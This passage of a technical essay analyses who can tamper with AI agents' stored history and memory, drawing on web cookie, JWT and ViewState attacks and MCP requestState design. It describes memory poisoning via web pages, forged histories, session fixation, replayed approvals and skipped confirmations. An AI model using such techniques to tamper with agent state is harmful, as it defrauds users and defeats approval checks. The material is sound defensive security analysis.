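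The identifier depends only on the path and the label only on the tool, so neither would reveal a change to the text. A message authentication code on each file would reveal one. Supermemory wouldn't need the key, so the code would detect changes by the service and its staff as well as by an intruder.

Mem0 and Zep are hosted services that extract facts from the parts of a conversation an application sends them, and the agent can search those facts later. Write access normally comes from an API key on the developer's server. A message authentication code is harder to use here because the service returns its own version of the text, and a tag on the original message can't confirm that the service extracted the right fact from it. The service would have to sign the facts itself, and the application would then have to trust the service.

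LangGraph, an agent framework, uses checkpointers to save an agent's progress after each step under an identifier for the conversation. The developer chooses the database, often PostgreSQL or SQLite, and anyone with a login that permits writing can change the saved progress. If the database is exposed to the internet without a password, anyone who can reach it can do the same.

LangGraph's own functions let developers edit saved state, which is useful when a person needs to correct an agent before it continues. LangGraph offers optional encryption for checkpoints, but even authenticated encryption wouldn't prevent a rollback to one saved before a payment.

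A relay receives the state in readable form. The client logs in to the relay with one key, and the relay logs in to the model vendor with another. Vercel says its relay, AI Gateway, changes only the model name when it forwards requests for OpenAI's compaction service, but customers have to trust Vercel on this.

Some relays change the history openly as part of the service. LiteLLM is a relay that gives applications a common interface to many vendors' models. According to LiteLLM's document *Claude Code*, it can imitate Anthropic's compaction feature for other companies' models by having a separate model summarise the history. When it passes a request to OpenAI's newer interface, OpenAI handles compaction instead. So the way an administrator configures the relay may determine which company's model writes the summary a coding agent receives.

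Anthropic has one check that can expose some changes to a history, whether made at a relay or on the client. On several recent models, the reasoning the API returns is tied to the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if any of these changes, the old reasoning fails the check. The API then either rejects the request or drops the reasoning, depending on a setting in the request. For some models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, which is an example of binding.

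This check is a partial exception to the rule that a vendor can't recognise an edited history, but it protects only the saved reasoning, not the whole conversation. Developers sometimes need to remove a password or injected text from a history, so Anthropic lets them remove the later reasoning too. The model then continues from the edited history. The check also varies by model, and Anthropic applies different rules to accounts created before 31 August 2026.

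### The case for letting the vendor hold the state

Vendor storage separates the agent's state from the people who use the agent. A customer of the travel company can't open a file and change an old approval. A browser extension can't rewrite the whole conversation either, because the client no longer sends it. The vendor can enforce access rules in one place, instead of relying on every application to check every message correctly.

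Storing state with a vendor can also make mistakes easier to trace. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* emphasises audit logs, restoration of earlier versions, and permissions that differ between stores. A folder of text files on a laptop has none of these unless someone adds them. Anthropic also reports that the Japanese company Rakuten reduced first-pass errors by 97% with agents that use this memory. The announcement gives no details of the comparison, so the figure is weak evidence about other applications, but it shows why a company might accept the risks of a writable store.

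The boundary doesn't stop induced writes, such as the false hotel preference that the travel agent saves from a web page. The version record will correctly identify the session that saved it, but someone would have to read the transcript to find that the claim came from the hotel's page.

The boundary also doesn't protect customers from the vendor's own staff. The vendor's software must be able to read and change the state to use it, so some of the staff could probably do so too, subject to internal controls that customers can't inspect. An API key gives similar power over the customer's own data. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code or on compromised machines, and anyone who steals one can use the same functions as the developer.

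A stolen model API key can do more damage when the vendor stores the conversation history than when the developer does. If the history is in the developer's database, the thief can use the key to run up a bill but not to read the database. If the vendor stores the history, the same key may also give access to customers' conversations. Vendor storage is a good defence against end users who might forge their history but a weaker one against a stolen key, so the best arrangement depends on which threat worries the developer more.

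### Who can write under each design

The table below covers both these designs and the client-held ones. "Direct" means the party can use its own access to change the stored state or the copy on its way to the model. Sending an ordinary new message doesn't count as a direct write. "Induced" means the party can only supply text that may lead the agent or a memory routine to make a change. "None" also covers cases where no separate party has that role.

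The entries apply when access controls work, each user has a separate conversation, and the developer's own application holds the API key. Anyone else who obtains the key has the developer's access. The relay column applies only if the client sends its requests through a relay.

| Design | User | Local software | Application developer | Model vendor | Storage provider | Relay operator | Other users or tenants | Agent | Authors of content the agent reads |
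|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History on a developer's server | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
| History resent by a web page | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
| Memory tool with the developer's storage | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
| Transcripts on a user's device | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Direct | Direct | Induced |
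| Instruction files in a shared project | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Induced |
| Memory files and databases on a user's device | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Direct | Direct | Induced |
| Conversation stored by the vendor | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
| Managed memory store, `read_write` | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | None | None | Induced | Direct | Induced |
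| Managed memory store, `read_only` | None | None | Direct | Direct | None | None | None | None | None |
| Memory in a consumer assistant | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | None | None | Direct | Direct | Induced |
| Hosted memory service | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
| Checkpoint database | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | Induced |
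| Summary written by a relay | Induced | Induced | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | None | Induced | Induced |

The model vendor has direct access to the state in every row, including those where it stores nothing. It receives the state in readable form and runs the model, so it could change the text before the model reads it. Nothing in the documents suggests that vendors alter customers' histories for their own purposes.

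A relay operator can change only the copy of a laptop's files that is in transit. The original file stays the same, which could make the change hard to find afterwards. For managed stores and consumer assistants, the vendor runs both the agent and the model, so there is normally no relay between them.

Local software has the same entry as the user throughout. On a laptop, this is because both can edit the files. With a consumer assistant, a malicious program may be able to use the signed-in browser to edit memories stored on the vendor's servers. That is usually harder than editing a text file, because operating systems and browsers give login sessions some protection.

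The "other users" column includes administrators, who can edit files on a managed laptop and can delete memories in some company accounts. In a shared project, it also includes colleagues who can change the repository. The company that hosts the repository counts as the storage provider. For a writable managed store, the entry is "induced" because several customers' sessions may share one store. One customer could then tell the agent something false, which the agent saves and later repeats to another customer. Giving each customer a separate store would prevent this.

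The agent's entry for a relay's summary is "induced" because a separate model writes the summary. The agent's earlier replies and web pages it has read can influence that model, but the agent doesn't control the final text.

Only the read-only store blocks writes from both the agent and the people whose content it reads. The agent can't use it to save what it learns during a session, so the store suits a refund policy better than a customer's preferences. The developer can still write to the store or replace it with one built from old transcripts.

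## How web applications fared with session data held by browsers

Websites have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, keeps nothing between requests. A site must therefore either store its own record of who has logged in or have the browser send that record with each request. Many sites kept the record in the browser, which avoided a database lookup and let any of their servers handle any request.

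The data usually travels in one of three forms. A cookie is a short piece of text that the server asks the browser to store and return with later requests. A hidden form field is a part of a web form that the page doesn't display but the browser submits with the rest. A token is a record of claims, such as "logged in as admin", and is usually signed. In a Stanford lecture on session management, Boneh says that cookies have no integrity, because users can change or delete a cookie's value.

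### Editable prices and forgeable logins

Early online shops often put an item's price in a hidden field. A buyer could save the page, change the price from 100 to 1 and submit the form, and the shop would charge 1. In February 2000 the security company Internet Security Systems warned that eleven shopping cart programs were open to such tampering. The fix was to send only the product number through the browser and look up the price on the server.

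Login cookies were harder to get right. In *Dos and Don'ts of Client Authentication on the Web*, Fu, Sit and colleagues (2001) examined how 27 popular sites recognised users who had already logged in. They weakened the protection on two sites, gained unauthorised access on eight, and extracted the secret key from one. The survey was informal, so we can't infer from it what share of all sites had these flaws. The researchers mainly considered an attacker who can't see anyone else's traffic and can only open accounts, send requests and study the replies, which nearly any user of a site can do.

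The site that lost its key was WSJ.com, run by the *Wall Street Journal*. It made each login cookie by joining the username to a secret string and scrambling the result with a Unix function called `crypt()`. The researchers thought the site's developers had expected this to work like a message authentication code, but `crypt()` ignores everything after the first eight characters of its input. With a seven-letter username, only one character of the secret affected the result, so an attacker could find it in at most 128 tries. The attacker could then use shorter usernames to find the rest, one character at a time. Finding the whole secret, "March20", took at most 1,024 queries, or about 17 minutes at one query per second. Guessing all eight characters at once would have taken about two billion years. With the secret, the researchers could make a valid cookie for any subscriber.

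Other sites identified users without any secret. The cookies at highschoolalumni.com contained ID numbers and email addresses, which anyone could look up in the site's public database. The bookseller FatBrain.com numbered its sessions in sequence, so an attacker could guess a customer's number, change the email address on the account and have the site send the password there. FatBrain encrypted its connection, which hid the forged request from eavesdroppers but didn't stop the site from accepting it.

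WSJ.com also relied on the browser to delete old cookies. It set them to expire after 11 hours, but the researchers kept theirs working indefinitely by editing a text file on their own computer. Changing the account's password didn't disable an old cookie either, because the cookie stayed the same.

### Remedies and a store credit of 20

The most robust remedy is to keep the state on the server and give the browser only an identifier. The identifier has to be long and random, or an attacker can guess it, as was possible at FatBrain. The server looks up the user's data on every request, and a site with several servers has to share that data among them.

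A site that wants to avoid the lookup can sign the data instead. Fu and colleagues propose a cookie with three parts, an expiry time *t*, the data *s*, and a MAC computed over both with the server's secret key *k*:

`exp=t & data=s & digest=MAC_k(exp=t & data=s)`

When the cookie comes back, the server checks the expiry time and recomputes the MAC, which added about 1.2 milliseconds to each request on 2001 hardware. The MAC covers the expiry time, so the user can't extend it. The fields also need separators. Without them, the user "alice" with the access right "admin" would produce the same text, and the same MAC, as the user "alicead" with the access right "min".

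A MAC doesn't hide the data, so a site can also encrypt the cookie or, as Fu and colleagues recommend, keep sensitive data on the server. Another option is to bind the cookie to a login session or a network address, though a user whose address changes then has to log in again.

Suppose a shop gives its customer Ana a store credit of 20 and records it in a signed cookie:

`user=ana & credit=20 & digest=MAC_k(user=ana & credit=20)`

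Ana changes the 20 to 200 and sends the cookie back. The MAC no longer matches, so the shop refuses the cookie.

Ana then restores the original cookie, saves a copy, and spends the credit on a book. The shop sends a new cookie with a credit of 0 and a matching MAC. She replaces it with the saved copy. The name is hers, the credit is 20 and the MAC is correct, so the shop sells her a second book. She can repeat this for as long as the shop accepts the cookie.

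The table shows how the other remedies would affect this attack. It also covers Ben, who has obtained a copy of the one cookie involved.

| Protection | Ana changes 20 to 200 | Ana reuses the old cookie | Ben uses a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| MAC | Fails | Works | Works |
| MAC and encryption | Fails | Works | Works |
| MAC and one-hour expiry | Fails | Works for an hour | Works for an hour |
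| MAC and binding to Ana's login session | Fails | Works during that session | Fails |
| Balance on the server, random identifier in the cookie | Fails | Fails | Works, until the balance runs out |

Encryption doesn't prevent reuse because Ana can copy the cookie without reading it. A MAC shows that the shop once wrote "credit=20" but not that the credit is still unspent. To check that, the shop has to keep its own record. Fu and colleagues suggest changing the cookie after every use and recording recent ones so that the server can recognise a repeat. But if the shop needs a record for each customer anyway, it might as well store the balance there.

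A signed cookie is also hard to cancel early. The server can tell the browser to delete it, but a user who kept a copy can keep using it until it expires. Changing the signing key cancels every customer's cookie at once. These limits apply to any signed state that a client stores, including the `requestState` field in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

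### Other parties who can set a cookie

Ana tampered with her own cookie, but an attacker can also plant a cookie in someone else's browser, sometimes without access to that person's device. In a session fixation attack, the attacker visits a site, receives an ordinary session identifier and plants it in the victim's browser. The victim then logs in. If the site keeps the same identifier after the login, the attacker can use it to get into the victim's account. A MAC wouldn't prevent this, because the site did issue the identifier. The standard defence is to issue a new identifier at login.

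The attacker can plant the cookie because browsers separate cookies less strictly than they separate other data. A page on one subdomain of example.com can set a cookie for all the others. The browser sends the server only each cookie's name and value, so the server can't tell who set it. In *Origin Cookies*, Bortz, Barth and Czeskis called this a serious design flaw and argued that cookies can't protect a session from an attacker who can host content on a related domain.

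An attacker on the network could also set a browser's cookies. A cookie marked "secure" is sent only over encrypted connections, but in 2015 an unencrypted page could still set or overwrite one. *Cookies Lack Integrity* (Zheng, Jiang et al., 2015) describes a cautious user who reads only the news on a café's wireless network. An attacker on that network can put a cookie for her bank into her browser, and it takes effect when she logs in to the bank at home.

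Sites could prevent this by using a setting called HSTS to tell browsers to use only encrypted connections for their whole domain. Zheng and colleagues scanned 961,857 popular domains and found that 152,679 offered valid encryption, but only 1,252 (0.13% of the total) had full HSTS. The situation has since improved, but Squarcina, Adão and colleagues reported in *Cookie Crumbles* (2023) that about 90% of websites were still exposed in 2022.

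To find out what an attacker could do with planted cookies, Zheng and colleagues tried them on large websites, using their own test accounts:

- In Gmail, they planted the attacker's own login cookies so that the browser sent them only with requests for the chat window. The victim saw their own email beside the attacker's chat account, so the attacker could invent a list of friends and pose as one of them.
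- At the Chinese retailer JD.com, they used the same method on one step of an online deposit. The victim approved the payment at the bank as usual, and the money went to the attacker's account.
- Amazon kept the details of a purchase in progress under two long-lived cookies that it hadn't tied to the user's login. An attacker who planted known values could follow the victim's purchases and potentially change the delivery address.
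- Bank of America strictly checked a cookie's contents on the login page but trusted it afterwards. The researchers planted a second cookie that the browser sent only to later pages.

The cookies used in the Gmail and JD.com attacks were genuine ones that Google and JD.com had issued to the attacker, so signing them wouldn't have helped. Neither site bound the separate requests that made up one page or one payment to the same user. The Bank of America case shows that a server must check returned data on every request, because each request can carry different values. Threatpost's *New Attacks Recall Old Problems with Browser Cookies* reported that the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University issued a public alert after the paper appeared.

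Browser makers later added protections, including one that reserves cookie names beginning with `__Host-` for cookies that a site sets for its own exact address over an encrypted connection. Squarcina and colleagues found ways around it. A 2020 change to the cookie standard allowed cookies with no name, which browsers sent as a bare value. An attacker could set that value to a protected name followed by an equals sign and some data, so the server received the same text as it would from a genuine protected cookie. Chrome and Firefox fixed this in 2022. The programming language PHP had a separate flaw, because it converted certain characters in cookie names to underscores, which could turn an unprotected name into a protected one.

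The same researchers built small test applications with 13 leading web frameworks, toolkits that save developers from writing their own login code. Nine of the frameworks had flaws that let an attacker interfere with a user's session. Three of those were open to session fixation, even though both the attack and its fix are well known. The tests mostly used default settings, so a careful developer could have avoided some of the flaws. The project led to 12 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, only 77 used the `__Host-` prefix in 2021 and 133 in 2022.

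Browser extensions can also write to session data. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) describes how they can create and edit cookies and remove the attributes that protect them.

An agent's message history has much the same weakness as a cookie, since a message's role doesn't show who wrote it. An agent service could also be vulnerable to a form of session fixation if it lets users continue any conversation whose identifier they present. An attacker could start a conversation, fill it with false history, and trick the victim into continuing it.

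### Tokens accepted without a valid signature

In the 2010s many sites adopted JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a standard format for signed claims. A JWT has a header, a set of claims and a signature. The header names the algorithm the server should use to check the signature. Developers get the checking code from a library, which should keep them from repeating the mistakes in the homemade schemes of 2001.

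In March 2015 the researcher Tim McLean reported on his site Chosen Plaintext (2015) that the same two flaws let attackers bypass the check in many of these libraries. The first involved the algorithm "none", which the standard includes for tokens protected in some other way. An attacker could write any claims, put "none" in the header and leave out the signature. Some libraries then accepted the token as valid.

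The second flaw let an attacker use the server's public key as if it were a secret key. With RSA, the server signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, whereas HMAC uses one secret key to both make and check a tag. An attacker could change the header from RSA to HMAC and compute the tag with the public key. The library would follow the header and run the HMAC check with the key it had been given for checking RSA signatures, which was that same public key, so the tags matched and the library accepted the forgery.

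Both flaws let the sender of a token decide how the server would check it. An April 2015 post to the oss-sec mailing list named six affected libraries, two of which appeared to have no patch yet.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the JWT standard, responded in February 2020 with RFC 8725. In it, Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2020), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, set out these rules, among others:

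- The application chooses which algorithms to accept, and the library must refuse all others.
- Each key works with exactly one algorithm.
- A password that a person could remember must not serve as an HMAC key, because an attacker who has one token can test guesses offline.
- If an issuer makes tokens for several applications, each token names its intended recipient, and other recipients reject it.
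- The rules for checking different kinds of token must not overlap, so that a token issued for one purpose fails when someone presents it for another.

The last two are forms of binding. They don't prevent someone from reusing a token with the right recipient for the right purpose, so Ana could still spend her credit twice.

The flaws have continued to appear. The security company CyberCX found that the authentication service of Auth0, which had published McLean's report on its blog, had a problem very similar to the "none" flaw. An August draft by Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), which would replace RFC 8725, describes software that blocked "none" but let "noNE" through because another part of the program ignored capitalization. The draft advises developers to list the algorithms they accept, since a list of forbidden ones can't cover every variation. RFC 8725 says that libraries "should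 not" accept "none" unless the application asks for it, and the draft strengthens this to "must not".

Another serious flaw, in the Java library pac4j-jwt, came to light in 2026. An attacker who had only a server's public key could forge a token for any user, including an administrator, and the library would accept it (Jha, *CVE-2026-29000*). Jha's company found the flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10. Earlier work had mostly reported flaws in JWT libraries one at a time, so Yang, Wang and colleagues have since developed a method for testing the libraries systematically (*Token Time Bomb*, 2026).

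In all of these attacks, RSA and HMAC worked as intended, but the software around them ran the wrong check or ignored the result. An agent developer who adds signatures to stored history should expect the same kind of mistake, and can avoid one version of it by choosing the algorithm and key on the server.

### Leaked keys and unsafe unpacking

A correct signature check protects session data only if the key stays secret. At WSJ.com, losing the key exposed every subscriber's login, and recent attacks on Microsoft's web software show that the damage can be much worse.

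Many pages built with ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, store their state, such as which options the user has selected, in a hidden field called ViewState. The browser sends ViewState back with each form. The server protects it with a MAC, and sometimes with encryption, using secrets called machine keys. ViewState is essentially the signed cookie that Fu and colleagues recommended, but stored in a hidden field.

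In February 2025 Microsoft reported that developers had been copying machine keys from public documentation and code repositories into their own sites. It had identified more than 3,000 of these public keys. In December 2024 an attacker had used one to send a malicious ViewState to a server, which accepted it and ran the attacker's code.

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, on servers that customers ran themselves. On many of these servers they installed a small program to steal the machine keys. Microsoft's update fixed the flaws, but an attacker who had the keys could still sign a ViewState that the updated server would accept. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace their machine keys as well.

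If the key that signs Ana's cookie leaked, she could write "credit=2000" with a valid MAC. The shop would lose money, but its software would still treat the value as a number. A leaked ViewState signing key lets someone run programs on the server because of how the server reads ViewState.

Programs hold their working data as objects, which combine values with code that acts on them. To store an object or send it elsewhere, a program converts it to a string of bytes, a step called serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. In some formats the bytes also name the types of object to build, and the program runs those types' setup code as it builds them. An attacker who controls the bytes can choose types already installed on the server and combine them so that their setup code carries out the attacker's command. The command can run before the application looks at any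 of the values, so a check that the credit is below 500 comes too late to stop it.

ViewState can carry objects of this kind. The MAC was meant to ensure that the server unpacked only bytes it had written itself, and once the key leaks, nothing else prevents the server from unpacking an attacker's bytes. Platforms other than Microsoft's have the same problem. *From Deserialization Attacks to JWT Validation Bugs* (Sood, 2026) lists Java serialization, PHP's `unserialize` and Python's `pickle` among the formats that have let attackers run code by sending crafted objects.

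The safer design is to store plain values, such as text and numbers, and have the program check each one before building objects from them. The same applies to the checkpoint databases that agent frameworks use. If a framework saves an agent's progress as Python objects, someone who can write to the database may be able to take over the server without having to influence the model.

### Fixed fields and free text

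Much of the web's experience carries over to agents. A model API that receives the whole conversation from its caller is like a shop that receives a price from a hidden field. Kaya and colleagues found eight website plugins that repeated the shops' mistake about 25 years later. Signing the history would expose edits but not replay, just as with Ana's cookie. The web's long record of faulty checks and leaked keys is a reason to doubt that agent developers will avoid these errors the first time.

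The comparison is weaker for the content of the stored data. Ana's cookie has two fields, a name and a credit. The shop's code can check that the name belongs to a customer and that the credit is a number between 0 and 500, and reject anything else. A forged cookie that passes these checks can still affect only what those two fields control. It can't make the shop send the book to a different address, because it has no address field.

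Suppose a travel agent's memory contains the note "Ana has agreed that bookings under €300 don't need her approval." A program has no simple rule for deciding whether an ordinary English sentence of reasonable length belongs there. The note could be a real preference, a careless summary or an attacker's invention. The model reads it and may skip the approval step. The note doesn't need to be in a special field to have this effect, and it could just as easily have been about refunds, passwords or which websites to trust.

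Agent state is more like a serialized object than a store credit in that reading it can trigger actions the attacker chose. But a crafted object that fits the server's software will usually run every time, whereas a model may ignore a planted sentence or flag it as suspicious.

A version of this problem occurs on the web as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to include a malicious script in its own page. Zheng and colleagues found that eBay, China Construction Bank and several other sites copied cookie contents into their pages without sufficient checks, so a planted cookie could carry a script that the victim's browser would run. Sites can prevent this by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that mark the start of code with harmless equivalents. Escaping works because the language of web pages has exact rules about where code begins. English has no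 such rules, so even if a developer labels a note as data, the model still has to read the note to use it and may follow an instruction inside.

A valid MAC also means less on an agent's history than on Ana's cookie, because the shop composed every word of the cookie.

Expiry and key replacement, two of the web's remedies, are harder to use with an agent's long-term memory. A shop can let a login cookie expire after an hour, and the customer only has to log in again, but a note about seating preferences is useless if it expires before the next trip. A site that suspects its signing key has leaked can replace it and log everyone out. An agent's operator who replaced the key would have to discard every note or sign them all again, and re-signing would give any forged notes valid signatures.

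Agent developers can still use fixed fields for the decisions that matter most. The travel company could record Ana's approval as a database entry containing her account, the flight, the fare and whether the approval has been used. Ordinary code would check that entry before each payment, regardless of what the agent's plan or memory contained. A false note could still lead the agent to recommend the wrong hotel, because hotel preferences are difficult to reduce to fields, but it couldn't authorise a payment.

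## Signed state in agent protocols, as specified and as tested

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for connecting agents to outside tools. For example, an airline can run an MCP server, a program that lists the airline's tools and carries out calls to them. Any agent that supports MCP can then search for flights. The MCP client is the part of the agent's software that communicates with these servers, and it may run on the user's laptop or on a developer's server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers, after a fourfold increase during the year.

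An MCP server often has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket or a question it has asked the user. The protocol had its own mechanism for this until July 2026. Now developers have to choose, as web developers did earlier, whether to store the data on the server and give the client an identifier or have the client carry the data.

### The end of sessions

Under the previous version, a client had to begin with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session ID (Vaswani 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). If it did, the client repeated the ID in every later request, and those requests had to reach the same machine unless all the machines shared a store of sessions.

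The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and the sessions. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine running the server can answer it. The protocol's blog listed no newer revision as of 23 November 2026.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026; SEP-2567) argues for removing sessions because they never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed them, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A shopping basket stored under a session could therefore vanish before the agent added a second item, or carry over into an unrelated conversation. A session also gave the agent only one instance of each kind of state. Several agents shopping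 together need a shared basket but separate browsers, and they can't get both by sharing a session or by using separate ones.

The proposal also includes a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, which a language model sorted into categories. About 90% didn't use the session ID in their own code, and 2.5% stored application data under it. Removing sessions therefore broke few of these servers, but the survey doesn't show how heavily people use those few.

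Older servers will remain in use for some time. The TypeScript kit, for example, keeps using the older protocol unless a developer opts in to the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

Two mechanisms replace sessions. A server that needs to keep data across several calls issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back. A server that has to interrupt a call to ask for something can give the client a string called `requestState`, which the client returns with the answer.

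### The rules for `requestState`

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out how an interrupted call works:

1. The client calls a tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. It sends its questions, a `requestState` string, or both.
3. The client obtains the answers, usually from the user, and makes the original call again with the answers and the string attached.
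4. The server reads the string, picks up where it left off and returns the result.

The server doesn't have to keep a record of the call between steps 2 and 4, because the `requestState` string contains whatever it needs to continue. The string doesn't need to be passed to the model. A forged value causes the server's code to act on false data, so `requestState` is much more like a signed cookie than a note in an agent's memory.

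The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for strong advice. Its main rules for the string are these:

- The client must return the string exactly as it received it, and must not inspect or modify it.
- The server must treat the string as attacker-controlled input.
- If the string influences authorization, resource access or business logic, the server must protect its integrity, for example with HMAC or authenticated encryption, and must reject a string that fails the check. It may omit this protection only when tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request.
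- To prevent replay, the server should include three things in the protected data and check them on return: the authenticated user, a short expiry time, and an identifier for the original request, such as the method name and a digest of the important parameters.
- If a string must work no more than once, the server must enforce that itself.

The rule for clients restrains only honest ones, because the server can't observe what a client does with the string. The server therefore has to allow for clients that break the rule.

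The binding rules are weaker than the integrity rule. A developer could sign the string without including the user's identity and still meet every "must" in the list, unless the string must work only once. If Ben then sent a string that the server had issued to Ana, the server might accept it because the signature would be valid.

### Skipping the confirmation

When the Model Context Protocol project announced the new design in May 2026, its example was a tool that prompts the user with "Delete 3 files?" before deleting them. The `requestState` in that example is written in base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse, and decodes to a step number and a list of three files. The final specification replaced it with a placeholder for an encrypted value.

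Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains what a client could do with an unprotected value like this one:

| Field | What the server sent | What the client returned |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1, waiting for confirmation | 2, confirmation received |
| Files | a, b and c | A system file that the client chose |
| Operation | Delete | Delete |

The server reads step 2, treats the deletion as already confirmed, and deletes the file. With a single edit, the client has skipped the confirmation question and changed which file is deleted. This matters most when the server has more access than the client, because the client can then make it delete a file that the client couldn't delete itself.

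A message authentication code prevents this edit. Alternatively, the server could keep the list of files in its own database and send only a reference. In either case, Körbächer suggests carrying as little as possible in the string. The client sends the original arguments again on the retry, so the string needs to hold only what the server can't work out from them. A server that reads the file names from those arguments should still check that the user is allowed to delete those files, since a client can put any name in a new call.

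The protection covers the string but not the user's answer, which the client sends beside it. A dishonest client can leave the string untouched and report that the user said yes. The Python kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, includes a sample client whose code always gives the same answer to the server's question. That is harmless in the sample, which only chooses a database region, but it shows that the server has only the client's report to rely on. Such a confirmation can catch an agent's mistakes when the client is honest, but it can't prove to the server that a person agreed.

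### Why a valid string can work twice

Suppose the travel agent calls an airline's payment tool. The server returns a request to confirm a €210 payment for Flight B, along with a signed string containing the fare. The string is valid for ten minutes and only for this user and this payment. The user agrees, the client repeats the call with the string and the user's answer, and the server processes the payment.

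Two minutes later the client sends the same request again. The user is the same, the string hasn't expired, and the payment matches, so the server takes another €210, just as the shop honoured Ana's spent credit. According to the specification, its binding measures limit how long a request can be replayed and prevent reuse by other users or for other requests, but "do not by themselves guarantee single-use".

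This could happen without an attacker. The July revision also removed clients' ability to reconnect to an interrupted response, so a client whose connection breaks must send the call again as a new request. An honest client that lost its connection just after the server took the payment would therefore resend the same approval.

To prevent a second payment, the airline has to record that it has used the approval. It could put a random number in each string, store the number when it processes the payment, and refuse any string whose number it has already stored. All the machines that might receive the retry have to share this record. They also have to check and store the number in one operation, or two copies arriving together could both succeed. The airline can delete each number once its string expires, which keeps the record small.

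This brings back some of the shared storage that the new design was meant to avoid. As Körbächer points out, though, a server needs it only for operations that must not happen twice, unlike a flight search, which can be repeated without harm.

### What the software kits protect by default

Most developers will use an official kit instead of writing their own cryptography, so the kits' defaults matter nearly as much as the specification.

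The TypeScript kit protects the string only if the developer sets up that protection. Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, part of the beta documentation, describes a helper that computes an HMAC over the data and an expiry time. The developer must supply a secret key of at least 32 bytes and connect the helper's checking function to the server. The helper doesn't encrypt the data.

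Python's standard server class, `MCPServer`, encrypts and authenticates the string automatically. A lower-level class in the same kit sends the string as written unless the developer adds that protection. In Ruby, the developer turns protection on by passing a key, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The PHP helper, described in Hertel's *RequestStateCodec*, uses an HMAC like the TypeScript one.

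| Kit | Who turns protection on | Method | Default expiry | Built-in binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | The developer | HMAC-SHA256 | 10 minutes | Optional, written by the developer |
| Python, `MCPServer` | On by default | AES-256-GCM encryption | 10 minutes for each round | User if known, method, tool and arguments |
| Python, low-level `Server` | The developer | AES-256-GCM encryption | 10 minutes for each round | Same as `MCPServer` |
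| Ruby | The developer | AES-256-GCM encryption | Yes | Method, tool and arguments |
| PHP | The developer | HMAC-SHA256 | 10 minutes | None |

The sample code for binding in the TypeScript documentation combines the method with the client's ID, which is weaker than it looks. The method is the same for every tool call, so a string from one tool would pass this check at another. The client's ID may identify an application rather than a person, and the Python documentation warns that one common kind of ID is the same for everyone who uses the same client software. A developer who copied the TypeScript sample could therefore wrongly believe that the server told users apart. The same page calls binding the user a "must", but the final specification says "should".

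The Python kit's protection goes beyond the specification. When the kit handles the questions itself, it also ties each recorded answer to the exact wording of the question. If a developer changes "Delete 3 files?" to "Permanently delete 3 files?", the server asks again. The kit can check the user's identity only if it has that identity, so when a separate login service sits in front of the server, the developer must pass the identity on.

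By default, `MCPServer` creates a new key each time it starts and never shares it. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* says this suits a server that runs as a single process. With several processes, one will reject strings that another issued, and the documentation describes this as a more common cause of rejection than an attack. A shared key fixes the problem but could leak, as ASP.NET's machine keys did. Replacing the key is fairly easy because old strings need to stay valid for at most about ten minutes after the change, and the kit lets servers accept both keys during that time.

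None of these helpers keeps a list of the strings that clients have already used, so a developer could turn on every protection in the table and still let the travel agent pay twice.

Before the final release, *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai, warned that MCP told developers to verify returned state without giving them a standard way to do it. Akamai sells products in this area, but the paper was right that the burden would fall on individual developers. The kits have reduced that burden, most of all in Python, but haven't removed it, and a server's safety now depends partly on the language its developer chose.

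### Handles in the conversation

With a handle, the data stays on the server. In Alexander's example, an agent calls a tool named `create_basket`, and the server returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes that identifier whenever it adds an item or checks out. MCP has no special format for handles, so a handle is ordinary text in a tool result and, later, in a tool call.

The old session ID was sent in a header that wasn't shown to the model. A handle becomes part of the agent's history, so anyone who can change the history can change which basket the agent uses. If compaction leaves the handle out of the summary, the basket still exists but the agent can no longer refer to it.

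This visibility lets an agent create two baskets, give one to another agent, or return to a basket after the user reopens the conversation. In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports that handles worked better than hidden session data because the model can pass them from one tool to another, but it gives no measurements.

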